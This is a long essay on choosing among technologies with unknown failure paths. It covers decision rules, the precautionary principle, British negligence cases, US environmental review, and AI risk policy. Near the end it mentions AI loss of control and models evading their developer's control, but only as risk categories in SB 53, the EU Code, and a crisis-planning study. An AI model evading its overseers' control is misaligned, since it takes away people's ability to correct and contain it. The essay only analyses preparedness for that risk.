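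Someone who gives a new technology a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe by some unknown route should explain what chance they would have given the telephone or the laser. If 100 earlier technologies had each carried an independent 10% risk, the chance that none of them caused such a catastrophe would be about 1 in 38,000. At 1% each, it would be about 37%. So 10% can't be the right default for every invention, though 1% could be. A critic who wants a higher figure for a new technology needs to say what sets it apart, such as an ability to copy itself. The critic can do this without describing a detailed failure path, and other people can then examine the reason.

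The size of the entry can also depend on how hard people have looked for failures. Suppose two teams search separately for ways a system could fail. One finds 40 and the other 30, with 24 on both lists. The first team found 24 of the second team's 30, or 80%, so it has probably found about 80% of all the failure paths, which implies a total of about 50. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are missing. If the teams had the same training, they probably missed the same things, and four is too low. The method also estimates only the number of missing paths, not their severity, and one of the missing four might be worse than all the rest. Still, an organisation that has done this has a better basis for a small entry than one that only asked its own designers.

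Some decisions don't require an estimate of the risk from unlisted failures. When a reactor's owner wants to change a maintenance schedule, the NRC looks at the difference in risk between the old schedule and the new one. Siu and colleagues note that many of the model's uncertainties affect this difference less than they affect either total. Any unlisted danger that adds the same risk under both schedules cancels out. If an analysis doesn't cover fires, Drouin and colleagues suggest limiting the change so that it doesn't affect equipment that protects against fire. The owner then doesn't need to know how large the fire risk is.

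This works much less well for deciding whether to introduce a new technology, because its unlisted failures all fall on one side of the comparison. It can help in choosing between two ways of introducing the technology. A small trial and a worldwide launch may share many unknown ways of failing, but the trial would usually expose fewer people to them and give its operators a chance to notice problems. Drouin and colleagues recommend monitoring for changes whose effects nobody can model in advance, and the NRC checks whether the monitoring would detect a decline in time. Drouin and colleagues also show how a precaution can fail against an unexpected danger, using the example of a person posted to watch for fires, who can deal with a slow-growing fire but not with a violent electrical fault.

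If a technology has no accident record, two careful people who follow all of this advice could still choose very different estimates for the unlisted failures, say 0.1% and 2%. If the listed paths add up to 0.1%, their estimates of the total risk will be about 0.2% and 2.1%, and they will have no data to check which is closer.

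## Which decision rules work when probabilities cannot be agreed on?

Two people may have to decide together whether to go ahead with a technology when one puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, the other puts it at 2.1%, and no data show who is closer. Whether their disagreement affects the decision depends on the value of each option and the rule they use to choose.

Suppose a country can introduce a new technology as it stands, introduce it with a general safeguard, or do without it. These invented figures give the value of each choice, perhaps in billions of dollars:

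| Option | If all goes well | If the technology fails |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1,000 |
| Proceed with the safeguard | 95 | −80 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |

The safeguard costs 5 and works against most of the ways the technology could fail, so it prevents most of the damage. Many real precautions cost more or work less well, which can change the answer.

### Expected value over a range of probabilities

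Let $p$ be the probability of failure. The expected values are then

$$\text{Proceed: } 100(1-p) - 1{,}000p = 100 - 1{,}100p$$

$$\text{Safeguard: } 95(1-p) - 80p = 95 - 175p$$

and 0 for stopping. Proceeding without the safeguard is best if $p$ is below about 0.54%, and stopping is best if $p$ is above about 54%. The safeguard is best everywhere in between. One expert can put the risk at 1% and another at 50%, and they have nothing to argue about as far as this decision is concerned.

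The estimates of 0.2% and 2.1%, however, fall on opposite sides of 0.54%. Adding the safeguard wastes about 3 by the first person's estimate, while leaving it out wastes about 14 by the second person's. The two could reasonably agree to add the safeguard because it risks less waste, without either of them changing their estimate.

Now suppose the danger comes from twenty independent failure paths, each with a probability of 0.3%, for a total of about 5.8%. Proceeding with the safeguard is then worth about 85, and proceeding without it about 36. But a rule that ignores every path below 0.5% would exclude all twenty, so failure would count as impossible and the rule would favor proceeding without the safeguard to save 5.

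These results depend heavily on the payoffs. If the safeguard cost 60 instead of 5, so that it yielded only 40 when all went well, proceeding without it would be slightly better even at a 5.8% probability of failure. If failure were a hundred times worse, with losses of 100,000 without the safeguard and 8,000 with it, the safeguard would be best only at probabilities between about 0.005% and 1.2%, and at 5.8% the country should stop. People who agree on the probability may therefore still disagree about what to do because they disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be.

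When some estimates of a risk are high enough to justify a safeguard and others are not, expected value alone doesn't settle the choice. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, discuss several rules for this situation. Suppose informed people's estimates run from 0.1% to 30%. One rule permits any option that comes out best on at least one estimate in the range, so it permits proceeding with or without the safeguard. A stricter rule permits only an option that comes out best on every estimate, and no option here does. Mogensen and Thorstad object that either rule gives a single estimate too much influence.

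The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out a more cautious rule in 1989, called maxmin expected utility. It compares the lowest expected value that any estimate in the range gives each option, and selects the option whose lowest value is highest. At 30%, the highest estimate in the range, proceeding is worth −230 and the safeguard 42.5, so the rule selects the safeguard. If one more person estimates 60%, the safeguard's lowest value drops to −10 and the rule selects stopping, however many people hold moderate estimates.

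Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate this objection with two tax policies that do equally well at the extremes of the range, although one does much better in the middle. The rule ranks them equally. One remedy is to leave poorly supported estimates out of the range, but the rule provides no way to decide which estimates are credible.

Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, objects to adding up everyone's gains and losses. A polluting factory may benefit a country as a whole while people living nearby bear the entire health risk and receive little of the money. Hansson proposes that each person has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, which should normally be overridden only when the exposure is in that person's own interest. If investors collect the 95 in the example and people living near the site would suffer the loss of 80, the table omits the important fact that the gain and the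 loss fall on different people. This objection applies equally to rules that don't use probabilities.

### Planning for the worst outcome

Maximin, the simplest rule that needs no probabilities, selects the option whose worst result is least bad. The worst results here are −1,000 for proceeding, −80 with the safeguard and 0 for stopping, so maximin selects stopping.

Maximin would make the same choice if the safeguarded technology offered a gain of 95,000 instead of 95, or if failure caused a loss of 1 instead of 80. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a paper on models that combine the climate and the economy, describes maximin decisions as often too conservative.

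Maximin doesn't always favour inaction, though. Suppose that doing without the technology could leave the country defenceless in an epidemic that costs 500. Stopping would then have the second-worst worst case, after using the technology without the safeguard, so maximin selects the safeguard. Maximin doesn't take the epidemic's probability into account, so adding a single scenario can reverse the decision, however unlikely that scenario is.

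In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended maximin for a limited set of cases, using conditions he took from John Rawls. Decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and find some possible outcomes of the other options unacceptable. The second condition rules out maximin in the example unless the country has little use for the 95. Gardiner added that the outcomes considered must be realistic, so someone has to judge which scenarios are realistic enough to include.

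### Choosing the smallest regret

Minimax regret takes missed benefits into account. An option's regret is the gap between its result and the best result possible in the same circumstances. If all goes well, the best result is 100 and stopping yields 0, so stopping has a regret of 100.

| Option | Regret if all goes well | Regret if the technology fails | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
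| Proceed with the safeguard | 5 | 80 | 80 |
| Stop | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The rule selects the safeguard, which has the smallest figure in the last column. It can also be used when people disagree about values. According to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, Iverson (2012) applied it to climate policy while varying the climate's sensitivity, the damage from warming, and the weight on environmental and economic goals.

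One weakness of this rule is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose someone proposes backing a rival technology, which would gain 50 if the first technology fails and lose 200 otherwise. Its largest regret is 300, so the rule rejects it. But the best possible result if the first technology fails is now 50 instead of 0. That raises the safeguard's largest regret to 130, while stopping's stays at 100. The rule now selects stopping, although nothing about the safeguard or the first technology has changed.

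The rule is also sensitive to how finely an analyst divides the failures. The safeguard's −80 could be the average of a loss of about 32 on each of nineteen paths and the full 1,000 on a twentieth, where the safeguard is useless. If the paths are equally likely, listing them separately hardly changes the expected value, but it raises the safeguard's largest regret to 1,000, and the rule then selects stopping. Because the rule ignores probabilities, one path where the safeguard is useless can decide the choice, however unlikely that path is.

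### Testing a policy against many futures

In robust decision making, which Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, analysts start with a policy and look for the conditions in which it would fail. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a study in which Robalino and Lempert (2000) examined whether governments should combine a carbon tax with subsidies for energy-efficient technology.

Robalino and Lempert first built a computer model of many different energy users, whose decisions affect the economy and so each other's later decisions. They chose to compare a tax, a subsidy, and both together. They then set plausible values for the model's inputs. Some were well known, such as the pre-industrial carbon dioxide concentration of 280 parts per million, but for others they had only a range. There were too many combinations to test, so a search algorithm picked 1,611 to represent the rest.

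They identified the five inputs that mattered most to the decision, varied them and recorded each policy's regret in each simulated future. The combined policy could beat the tax alone if energy users had different preferences and if either the new technologies became much more economical at scale or people learned from adopting them. The last step was to search the full range of inputs for cases that contradicted the result and, if necessary, revise the policies and start again.

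Robalino and Lempert brought in probabilities near the end of their analysis, when they mapped which policy was better for different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy that departs from standard assumptions about learning and scale. The combined policy was better when both probabilities were moderate or large. People then need to agree only on whether both probabilities are at least moderate, which is much easier than agreeing on dozens of exact numbers.

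Scenario discovery is the search for conditions in which a policy fails. One common algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method, begins with all the simulated futures. At each step, it trims a thin slice from the range of one input, choosing the slice that leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining futures. The analyst stops at a group that contains most of the failures and not too many successes.

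Suppose the country in the example simulates 1,000 futures with the safeguard and finds unacceptable losses in 120 of them. The algorithm might pick out 150 futures in which the technology spreads nationwide within a year and faults go unnoticed for more than six months. If the policy fails in 90 of those 150, the group contains three quarters of all the failures, and the policy fails in only 30 of the other 850 futures. The country could slow the introduction or improve its monitoring, then test the new plan the same way. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* describes a similar process for flood walls, in which early results can lead to wall layouts that nobody had considered.

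Planners use the failure scenarios they find to fix the policy, much as engineers use crash tests. But a simulation can find only the failures that its equations allow. A model of the Castle Bravo bomb that treated lithium-7 as inert would not have predicted the real yield, however many times it was run.

### What counts as good enough

Decision makers still have to choose an option after running these simulations. Researchers who use robust decision making sometimes present it only as a way to frame a decision, but they also tend to recommend options that perform acceptably across a wide range of futures. Mogensen and Thorstad call the norm of choosing such options robust satisficing, and ask what justifies it.

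A lot depends on how large a loss the country considers acceptable. If it can accept a loss of up to 100, both the safeguard and stopping are acceptable whatever happens, and it can choose the safeguard for its larger gain. If it can't accept any loss, only stopping is acceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance from Lempert and colleagues on how small a regret has to be to count as small.

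They also worry that the norm relies on probabilities after all. A policy that succeeds in 900 of 1,000 simulated futures seems better than one that succeeds in 600 only if the futures carry roughly equal weight, which looks very much like giving them equal probability. An analyst could also raise the count by adding many nearly identical futures in which a favoured policy does well, much as a critic could pad a list of disasters with slight variations of the same one.

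Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible answer to this problem for analysts who count probability estimates instead of futures. If the evidence is too vague to support any exact probability, then no estimate in the range is correct, and a weight on an estimate isn't the probability that it is correct. They aren't sure how persuasive this is, and it doesn't help the usual form of robust decision making, which counts simulated futures, because exactly one future will happen.

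A better defence of settling for "good enough" is that it usually avoids splitting support between similar options. The alternative, choosing the option that comes out *best* on the largest number of estimates, resembles an election where each voter names one favourite. Suppose 60% of the estimates favour combining a tax with a subsidy and 40% favour a tax alone. If someone proposes two versions of the combined policy and the 60% splits evenly between them, each version gets 30% and the tax alone wins with 40%. Settling for "good enough" is closer to approval voting, where voters name every candidate they find acceptable, so most supporters of one combined policy would also approve the other. A country choosing among several similar safeguards could have the same problem with picking the most frequent favourite.

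There is little evidence about whether the method improves long-term decisions. Mogensen and Thorstad note that existing studies look at how people use and perceive the tools, because the long-term results aren't known yet. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, says the method can repair fractured conversations among experts, decision-makers and the public. That would be valuable where people can't agree on a model, though they could still make a bad decision after talking more productively.

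### Preparing governments for AI emergencies

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of reasoning to AI policy in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They argue that governments rely too much on ranking risks by likelihood. Influenza topped the British government's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the government didn't prepare for a virus that spreads through people without symptoms, as COVID-19 did.

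Mengesha and colleagues instead ask what capabilities a government would need across many different emergencies. They cover four dangers: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyber threats. For each danger, they look for scenarios that cover all eight combinations of three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm is intended. They then rate whether each capability would apply in a scenario, could be ready in time and would be necessary, how effective it would be, and what side effects it would have.

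Analysts can apply several decision rules to the same ratings. In a pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. If that result holds up, governments could start on both before agreeing on the probabilities or on how cautious to be. The main exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32%, the highest share.

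The evidence so far is thin. The research team supplied the ratings itself and covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, each rated at most twice. It considers the ranking tentative. The results are also shares of scenarios, so the same worry about hidden weights applies. The team notes that 12 of 15 American national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities drawn from them. Covering every combination of a few stated features makes the choice of scenarios easier to see, but different features could still produce a different ranking.

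The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) advises planners to use forecasts to choose scenarios worth preparing for, instead of building plans around one predicted date. Language models largely drafted the report under researchers' direction. It also recommends deciding in advance what would prompt a change of plan, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own. It adds that a 20% forecast of some event gives a decision-maker little information about whether a particular action would change that figure.

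Neither publication tests AI policies on thousands of simulated futures. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, calls for such tests and says its author knew of nobody running them. The proposal warns that where governments and companies keep developments secret, the signs that should prompt a change of plan may appear too late. It also warns that organisations relying on one shared model could all make the same mistake.

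### Is the precautionary principle a consistent rule?

The precautionary principle allows people to act against a possible danger before science has established that the danger exists. *Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002) traces the principle back at least to German environmental law of the 1970s. Under most of its versions, an uncertain threat makes some kind of action mandatory. To use such a rule, people have to specify which threats count, how much evidence they need, what action follows and how binding it is.

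The 1992 Rio Declaration requires less, stating only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage. Sandin and colleagues regard this as a restriction on what people may argue, because it doesn't tell anyone which action to choose.

Martin Peterson, a co-author of that defence of the principle, argued four years later that it can't serve as a rule for choosing between actions. He began with a version so weak that he thought every supporter would accept it. If one action is sufficiently more likely than another to have a "fatal" outcome, people should choose the other, provided that the fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely. He then added three conditions:

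- People can rank all the available actions consistently.
- They never prefer an action to one that does at least as well in all circumstances.
- If an ordinary outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better one, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.

Peterson proved that the four requirements contradict each other and concluded that the precautionary one was at fault.

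Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, accepts the proof but rejects its premises. One objection is that Peterson's framework requires a complete list of outcomes, although many supporters think the principle matters most when nobody has such a list. Another is that Peterson's last condition assumes people can trade off fatal outcomes against ordinary ones, which the principle denies. The second objection saves the principle from contradiction but makes it much more restrictive. Someone who refuses all such trades and counts the failure in the payoff example as fatal would have to stop, however large the benefits.

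The third objection is the most relevant when there are many unlikely failure paths. Peterson's version compares actions only by the probability of their most likely fatal outcome. In Boyer-Kassem's example, a nuclear plant is leaking and a repair team can use one of two methods. Suppose, for illustration, that the first method would kill the team in one situation, which has a 10% probability. The second would kill them in any of ten other situations, each with a 3% probability, perhaps because ten different devices could explode. Under Peterson's version, the team would compare 10% with 3% and choose the second method, although its total risk is 30%.

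If someone describes the ten situations as one, the same version selects the first method. This is the disjunction problem again, and it seems to show that Peterson's formula misrepresents what supporters of precaution want. Boyer-Kassem conjectures, but does not prove, that a version covering all the fatal outcomes would be consistent with the other requirements.

### What should trigger precaution?

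Critics also say that the principle would forbid everything. The philosopher Neil Manson, among others, argued that any action might have unforeseen catastrophic consequences. For example, either taking tomorrow off or going to work might somehow start a world war.

Sandin and colleagues reply that precaution requires some evidence of a hazard, and that they could find no authoritative version of the principle that requires action without it. This answers the day-off example, but it is less effective against the practical version of the charge. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that regulations create risks of their own. A ban on one pesticide may lead farmers to use a worse one, and there may be good evidence that it will. When there is evidence of danger on both sides, people have to compare the dangers, and a rule triggered by evidence of a hazard doesn't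 tell them how. Sunstein preferred a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can estimate.

The reply also depends on separating credible harms from merely possible ones. Hansson's test for mere possibility arguments can help. An argument fails the test if an equally good argument supports the opposite action. The argument that a day off might start a war fails. A laboratory finding that a new chemical kills fish could pass, unless someone has comparable evidence of harm from doing without the chemical.

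However, the test compares the evidence people have, which depends on where they have looked. If a company has studied only its product's benefits, the dangers may seem like mere possibilities because nobody has investigated them. The benefits can seem just as speculative when researchers study only the dangers. Before dismissing a danger as a mere possibility, it helps to ask whether anyone has looked for evidence of it.

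Hansson thinks that acting on a claim can require less evidence than accepting it as established science. Scientists have good reasons to demand strong proof before a claim enters the textbooks, but weaker evidence may justify restricting a chemical that could be poisonous. Sweden's 1985 chemicals law, for example, required only a "reasonable scientific foundation" for precautionary measures. Hansson still thinks both decisions should use the same evidence and give it the same relative weight.

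The payoff example suggests that the standard of evidence should also depend on how much would be lost by taking the precaution. Evidence that makes failure more than 0.54% likely justifies the safeguard, but only a probability above 54% would justify giving up the technology. A single standard would be either too strict for the safeguard or too lenient for the ban.

One trigger for precaution, which the philosopher Daniel Steel considered in 2015 and Boyer-Kassem quotes, is a "scientifically plausible mechanism" by which an activity could lead to a catastrophe. The mechanism must be possible and have some scientific support. The critics of recombinant DNA could have tried to meet this requirement with their *E. coli* scenario, without showing that an epidemic was likely.

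But a harm that nobody has thought of can't meet this standard. Boyer-Kassem gives the example of chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, which unexpectedly damaged the ozone layer. Companies began selling these chemicals around 1930, and chemists first proposed the mechanism in 1974, so a trigger that required a proposed mechanism would have had no effect for more than forty years. People did know that the chemicals were unusually stable, which was part of their appeal, and that they escaped into the air. A trigger based on those two facts could have applied without any scenario. It would also have applied to many harmless substances, so it could have justified monitoring the atmosphere much more easily than a ban.

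## When do courts and regulators require a specific scenario?

Courts faced the demand for a specific scenario long before anyone argued about AI. Defendants who have carelessly injured someone often argue that nobody could have predicted such an accident, and judges must then decide how much of it the defendant needed to foresee. Regulators face the same question before any accident, when they decide which dangers a company or agency must study.

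### The boy and the paraffin lamp

The leading British case is *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, decided by the House of Lords in 1963. In November 1958, Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended during an evening tea break. It was nine feet deep, with a tent over it and four paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took a lamp into the tent and explored the hole. After they had climbed out, the younger boy tripped over the lamp and knocked it in. Paraffin escaped, turned to vapour and exploded. The boy fell into the hole and was severely burned.

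Experts considered this chain of events very unlikely, and the Scottish courts rejected the boy's claim because the workers could not have foreseen an explosion. On appeal, according to the law review article *Remoteness of Damages*, the Post Office's lawyer accepted that the workers might have foreseen minor burns but argued that a thirty-foot flame was different in kind.

All five judges in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, disagreed. They held that the workers should have expected that children might play with a lamp and burn themselves, which is what happened, though in a strange way and with worse injuries than expected. Lord Guest said that an explosion was only one of the ways in which paraffin could burn someone. Lord Jenkins pointed out that the narrower view would let a boy claim damages if he spilled burning paraffin on his clothes but not if the lamp exploded in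 his face. Lord Pearce thought it unfair to ask for too much precision because "the facets of misadventure are innumerable."

A careless person is therefore liable for harm of a foreseeable kind, even if nobody could have foreseen how it would happen or how bad it would be. Suppose a child left alone with such lamps has a 1 in 50 chance of a burn, and explosions cause 1 in 1,000 of those burns. The chance of a burn from an explosion is only 1 in 50,000, but the workers had to consider the 1 in 50 chance of any burn. Someone left on guard would have protected the boys from burns, whatever the cause.

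Probability still matters, because the judges relied on an older principle that injury must be probable enough for a reasonable person to anticipate it, not just remotely possible. The carelessness must also have caused the harm. Lord Reid discussed an earlier case in which a man carrying an urn of hot tea let it slip and scalded some children. He said that if the ceiling had fallen and upset the urn, the owners would not have been liable just because they had failed to move the children away.

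### A splash or an eruption?

Later in 1963, the Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd*. A factory treated metal parts in a bath of molten cyanide salt at 800 degrees Celsius. A worker accidentally knocked the bath's asbestos cement cover into the liquid, and two men moved closer to see where it had gone. A minute or two later, the liquid erupted and burned people nearby. Experiments afterwards showed that asbestos cement always gives off water above 500 degrees, and the water turns to steam and throws liquid out of the bath. Factories in Britain and the United States had used such covers for more than twenty years without anyone suspecting this.

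One of the injured men argued that his case was like the boy's, because everyone knew that an object falling into the bath could splash someone with molten salt, and the eruption was just a bigger splash. The judges rejected this argument. One of them, Lord Pearce, had said a few months earlier that misadventure takes innumerable forms, but he now thought it "quite unrealistic" to treat the eruption as a variant of a splash.

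In both cases, an unexpected explosion burned someone near a known source of heat, so the two decisions are hard to reconcile from the injuries alone. Lord Justice Diplock gave a better reason for the difference. A splash would have reached only about a foot from the bath, so the duty to prevent splashes protected people standing that close. The cover slid in with little or no splash, and no splash reached the injured man.

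The trial judge had found for the injured man, and his argument resembles many warnings about new technologies. He reasoned that people knew *some* substances explode in such heat, so the factory should have taken every precaution to keep out anything that might explode. Diplock replied that the bath was meant to have things put in it. On the trial judge's view, the factory would have been liable for any explosion, however carefully it had checked that a substance was safe.

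The appeal judges had good reason not to punish the factory for ignorance that everyone in the industry shared. But their ruling took away the man's £150 in damages, and the other claims from the accident, including one over a death, depended on the result. Once the experiments had revealed the danger, a factory that dropped a cover into its bath could no longer call the eruption unforeseeable, so later victims could win damages that the first victims could not.

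### How broad is a kind of harm?

The rule is hard to apply because it is hard to say what counts as a kind of harm. In 1990, two boys aged 13 and 14 were repairing a rotten boat abandoned beside a block of council flats in south London, which they planned to sail. They had propped it up on a car jack and some wood, and the boat fell on the older boy and left him paraplegic. The council had known about the boat and had meant to remove it. It admitted that leaving the boat there was negligent, but denied that it could have foreseen this accident.

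The trial judge described the risk as children meddling with the boat and suffering some physical injury, and awarded the boy £621,710. The Court of Appeal defined the risk more narrowly in *Jolley, R (on the application of) v London Borough Of Sutton* (1998). The judges thought the council should have foreseen that a child playing on the boat might fall through a rotten plank, but not that teenagers would jack it up and work underneath. In *Jolley v Sutton London Borough Council* (2000), the House of Lords restored the trial judge's decision and his broader description.

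Courts face the disjunction problem when they decide whether an accident was foreseeable. A lawyer can describe almost any accident in enough detail to make it look unforeseeable, or vaguely enough that anyone could have foreseen it. For example, the same accident could accurately be described as "a boat falls off a car jack on to a boy who is mending it", which sounds like a freak accident, or as "a child gets hurt on a derelict boat", which sounds bound to happen sooner or later.

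One way to choose between descriptions is to ask which accidents the neglected precaution would have prevented. Removing the boat would have prevented both a fall through the planks and the accident with the jack, so it makes sense to group them. A guard at the manhole would have prevented both ordinary burns and the explosion. The test is less helpful for the cyanide bath, because the answer depends on which precaution we consider. Keeping the cover from falling in would have prevented both the splash and the eruption, but keeping everyone a foot away would have prevented only injuries from the splash.

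The courts have not adopted that test or any other formula. The student guide *Jolley v Sutton* quotes Lord Steyn's view that the question needs "an intense focus on the circumstances of each case." Building Law Monthly's *Occupier Liable to Child for Injuries Sustained* read the decision to mean that courts should not give too much weight to earlier cases with similar facts. The foreseeability rule dates from a 1961 decision about oil spilled in Sydney Harbour. The judges hoped it would make the law simpler than the old test of whether harm was a direct result. *Remoteness of damage in negligence*, a comment on the boat case written before the final appeal, says this hope "has failed dismally."

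Judges still disagree about where to draw the line. In the Court of Appeal's *Clay v TUI UK Ltd* (2018), a faulty lock had trapped a family on a hotel balcony in Tenerife at about one in the morning. After half an hour, the father tried to step across to the next balcony. The ledge gave way and he fell about 20 feet and fractured his skull. The majority relied on the trial judge's finding that the hotel could not have foreseen a guest climbing on to the ledge, which nobody was known to have tried in 22 years at a hotel of more than 500 rooms. The dissenting judge asked whether a trapped guest might get hurt trying to escape in some way, and thought that this was foreseeable. (The claim failed mainly because the majority thought the father's own decision, rather than the lock, had caused his fall.)

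### Small risks that cost nothing to remove

British judges don't use a fixed probability threshold either. In a 1951 case, a batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground and injured a woman about 100 yards away. Balls had left the ground only about six times in thirty years, and the House of Lords held that the club could ignore such a small risk.

The oil fire in Sydney Harbour led to a second ruling, in 1966. In the first case, the evidence was that nobody could have foreseen that oil on water would burn. In the second, brought by the owners of damaged ships, the judges found that a competent ship's engineer would have known there was a slight risk. They said a reasonable person ignores a small risk only for a good reason, such as the expense of removing it. Stopping the discharge of oil would have cost nothing, so there was no good reason to ignore the risk.

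The House of Lords applied this reasoning to the boat. According to the case summary, the council gained nothing by leaving it there, so it was liable for an injury that was foreseeable "though … not particularly likely." This seems a much better rule than a de minimis threshold, since it allows people to play cricket but still requires them to remove wrecks. It also means that negligence law gives little support to those who demand a *likely* path to harm when the precaution costs little.

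### Worst cases in American environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires American federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major project before approving it, although the Act doesn't forbid them to approve a harmful one. Unlike a court in a negligence case, which already knows how the accident happened, an agency therefore has to decide which possible accidents to include in the study.

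In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body that wrote the rules for environmental impact statements, required federal agencies to describe the worst case, and indicate how probable it was, if they wanted to go ahead without important information. The rule applied when an agency could not obtain the information or could do so only at exorbitant cost.

In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), an appeals court enforced the rule by requiring the US Army Corps of Engineers to consider the possibility of a supertanker losing all its oil in Galveston Bay before permitting a port project. Another appeals court required a worst-case analysis from an agency that wanted to spray herbicides on Oregon forests, because scientists did not know whether any dose was free of cancer risk.

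Critics objected that an analyst can always imagine something worse than the stated worst case. If the worst case is one tanker spilling its whole cargo during a hurricane, for example, an analyst can imagine two tankers doing so. The Council came to share this concern and replaced the rule in 1986. Agencies no longer had to identify a worst case, but they had to consider catastrophic effects even if their probability was low, provided that the analysis was supported by "credible scientific evidence" and was not based on "pure conjecture."

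The 1986 wording in effect requires a possible path to harm with some evidence behind it. Like the "scientifically plausible mechanism" proposed as a trigger for precaution, this requirement misses dangers that nobody has thought of. But it stopped agencies from leaving out a danger just because it was improbable. The Supreme Court accepted the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a dispute over a ski resort, and held that the Act itself had never required a worst-case analysis.

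The Council withdrew all of its rules, effective April 2025, after an order from President Trump that January. Agencies now follow the Act and their own procedures. Congress had amended the Act in 2023 to refer to "reasonably foreseeable" effects, but the amendment does not address low-probability catastrophes. In May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies about how far a study should go. An agency may still choose to study an unlikely catastrophe, but it is now harder for an opponent to force it to.

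### "Remote and speculative" nuclear accidents

In the early 1970s, US nuclear regulators left severe accidents out of their environmental studies because they considered them too improbable to discuss. In these accidents, so many safety systems would fail in succession that the reactor would suffer more damage than its designers had planned for. A federal appeals court accepted this exclusion in *Carolina Environmental Study Group v. United States* (1975), reasoning that the National Environmental Policy Act doesn't require discussion of remote and highly speculative consequences. Four years later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began including severe accidents in its environmental studies.

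Later courts looked more closely at what "remote and speculative" means. In 2006 an appeals court reviewed the NRC's refusal to study a terrorist attack on a proposed storage site for used fuel at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. The NRC had refused partly because nobody could calculate the probability of an attack. The court said a risk isn't negligible just because nobody can put a number on it, and noted that the NRC was itself taking precautions against such attacks. Three years later another appeals court disagreed that the NRC had to study terrorism. It held that an attack on a New Jersey reactor would not be closely enough connected to the NRC's decision to extend the plant's licence.

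*New York v. NRC* (2012) set out the most exact test. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had found that a fire in the pools where nuclear plants keep used fuel was very unlikely, and it had not examined the consequences of one. The court held that an agency must normally consider both the probability of an accident and its consequences, and may skip the consequences only if the probability is effectively zero.

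The test makes good sense in terms of expected value. But someone still has to decide when a probability is close enough to zero, and an agency can still split a risk into accidents that each look remote.

### Which AI risks the rules name

Legislators and companies writing rules for AI have had to make similar choices without an accident record. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to be open about how they manage "catastrophic risk." The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of these things:

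- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Some items on this list are more specific than others. The first is defined by a type of weapon. The last is the closest thing in the law to a general safeguard, because it does not specify how the model escapes control or what it does next, and so covers many failure paths, including some that nobody has described.

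The requirement of a single incident again makes the result depend on how outcomes are divided. Sixty deaths that a model helped to cause could count as a catastrophe if they happened in one attack, but would not if they happened separately in sixty towns. The definition also excludes slow damage, such as a gradual loss of public trust in evidence. The law protects employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk, but an employee with a strong but vague worry might reasonably wonder whether it is specific enough.

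The European Union asks for scenarios directly in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Companies can sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to look for risks that could affect society as a whole. They must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk they identify, they develop scenarios of how it could happen, which guide their risk modelling and estimates of probability and severity.

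The Code doesn't require a scenario to be likely before a company has to work on it. It also makes the developer responsible for finding the dangers, much as aviation rules require manufacturers to find the dangerous failures in their own designs. The Code leaves the number of scenarios and their detail to what is "appropriate", so a company could choose scenarios that its existing safeguards handle well. The Code partly makes up for this by calling for open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviour instead of checking for listed dangers.

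OpenAI set its own criteria in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the document that explains how the company tracks severe dangers from its models. To become a "tracked category", a risk had to meet five conditions:

- Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the AI capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests can follow the capability that creates the danger.
- Severe: the harm could include thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
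- Net new: people could not have caused the harm in the same way, or on the same scale, with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm is immediate, or nobody can feasibly prevent it once it has begun.

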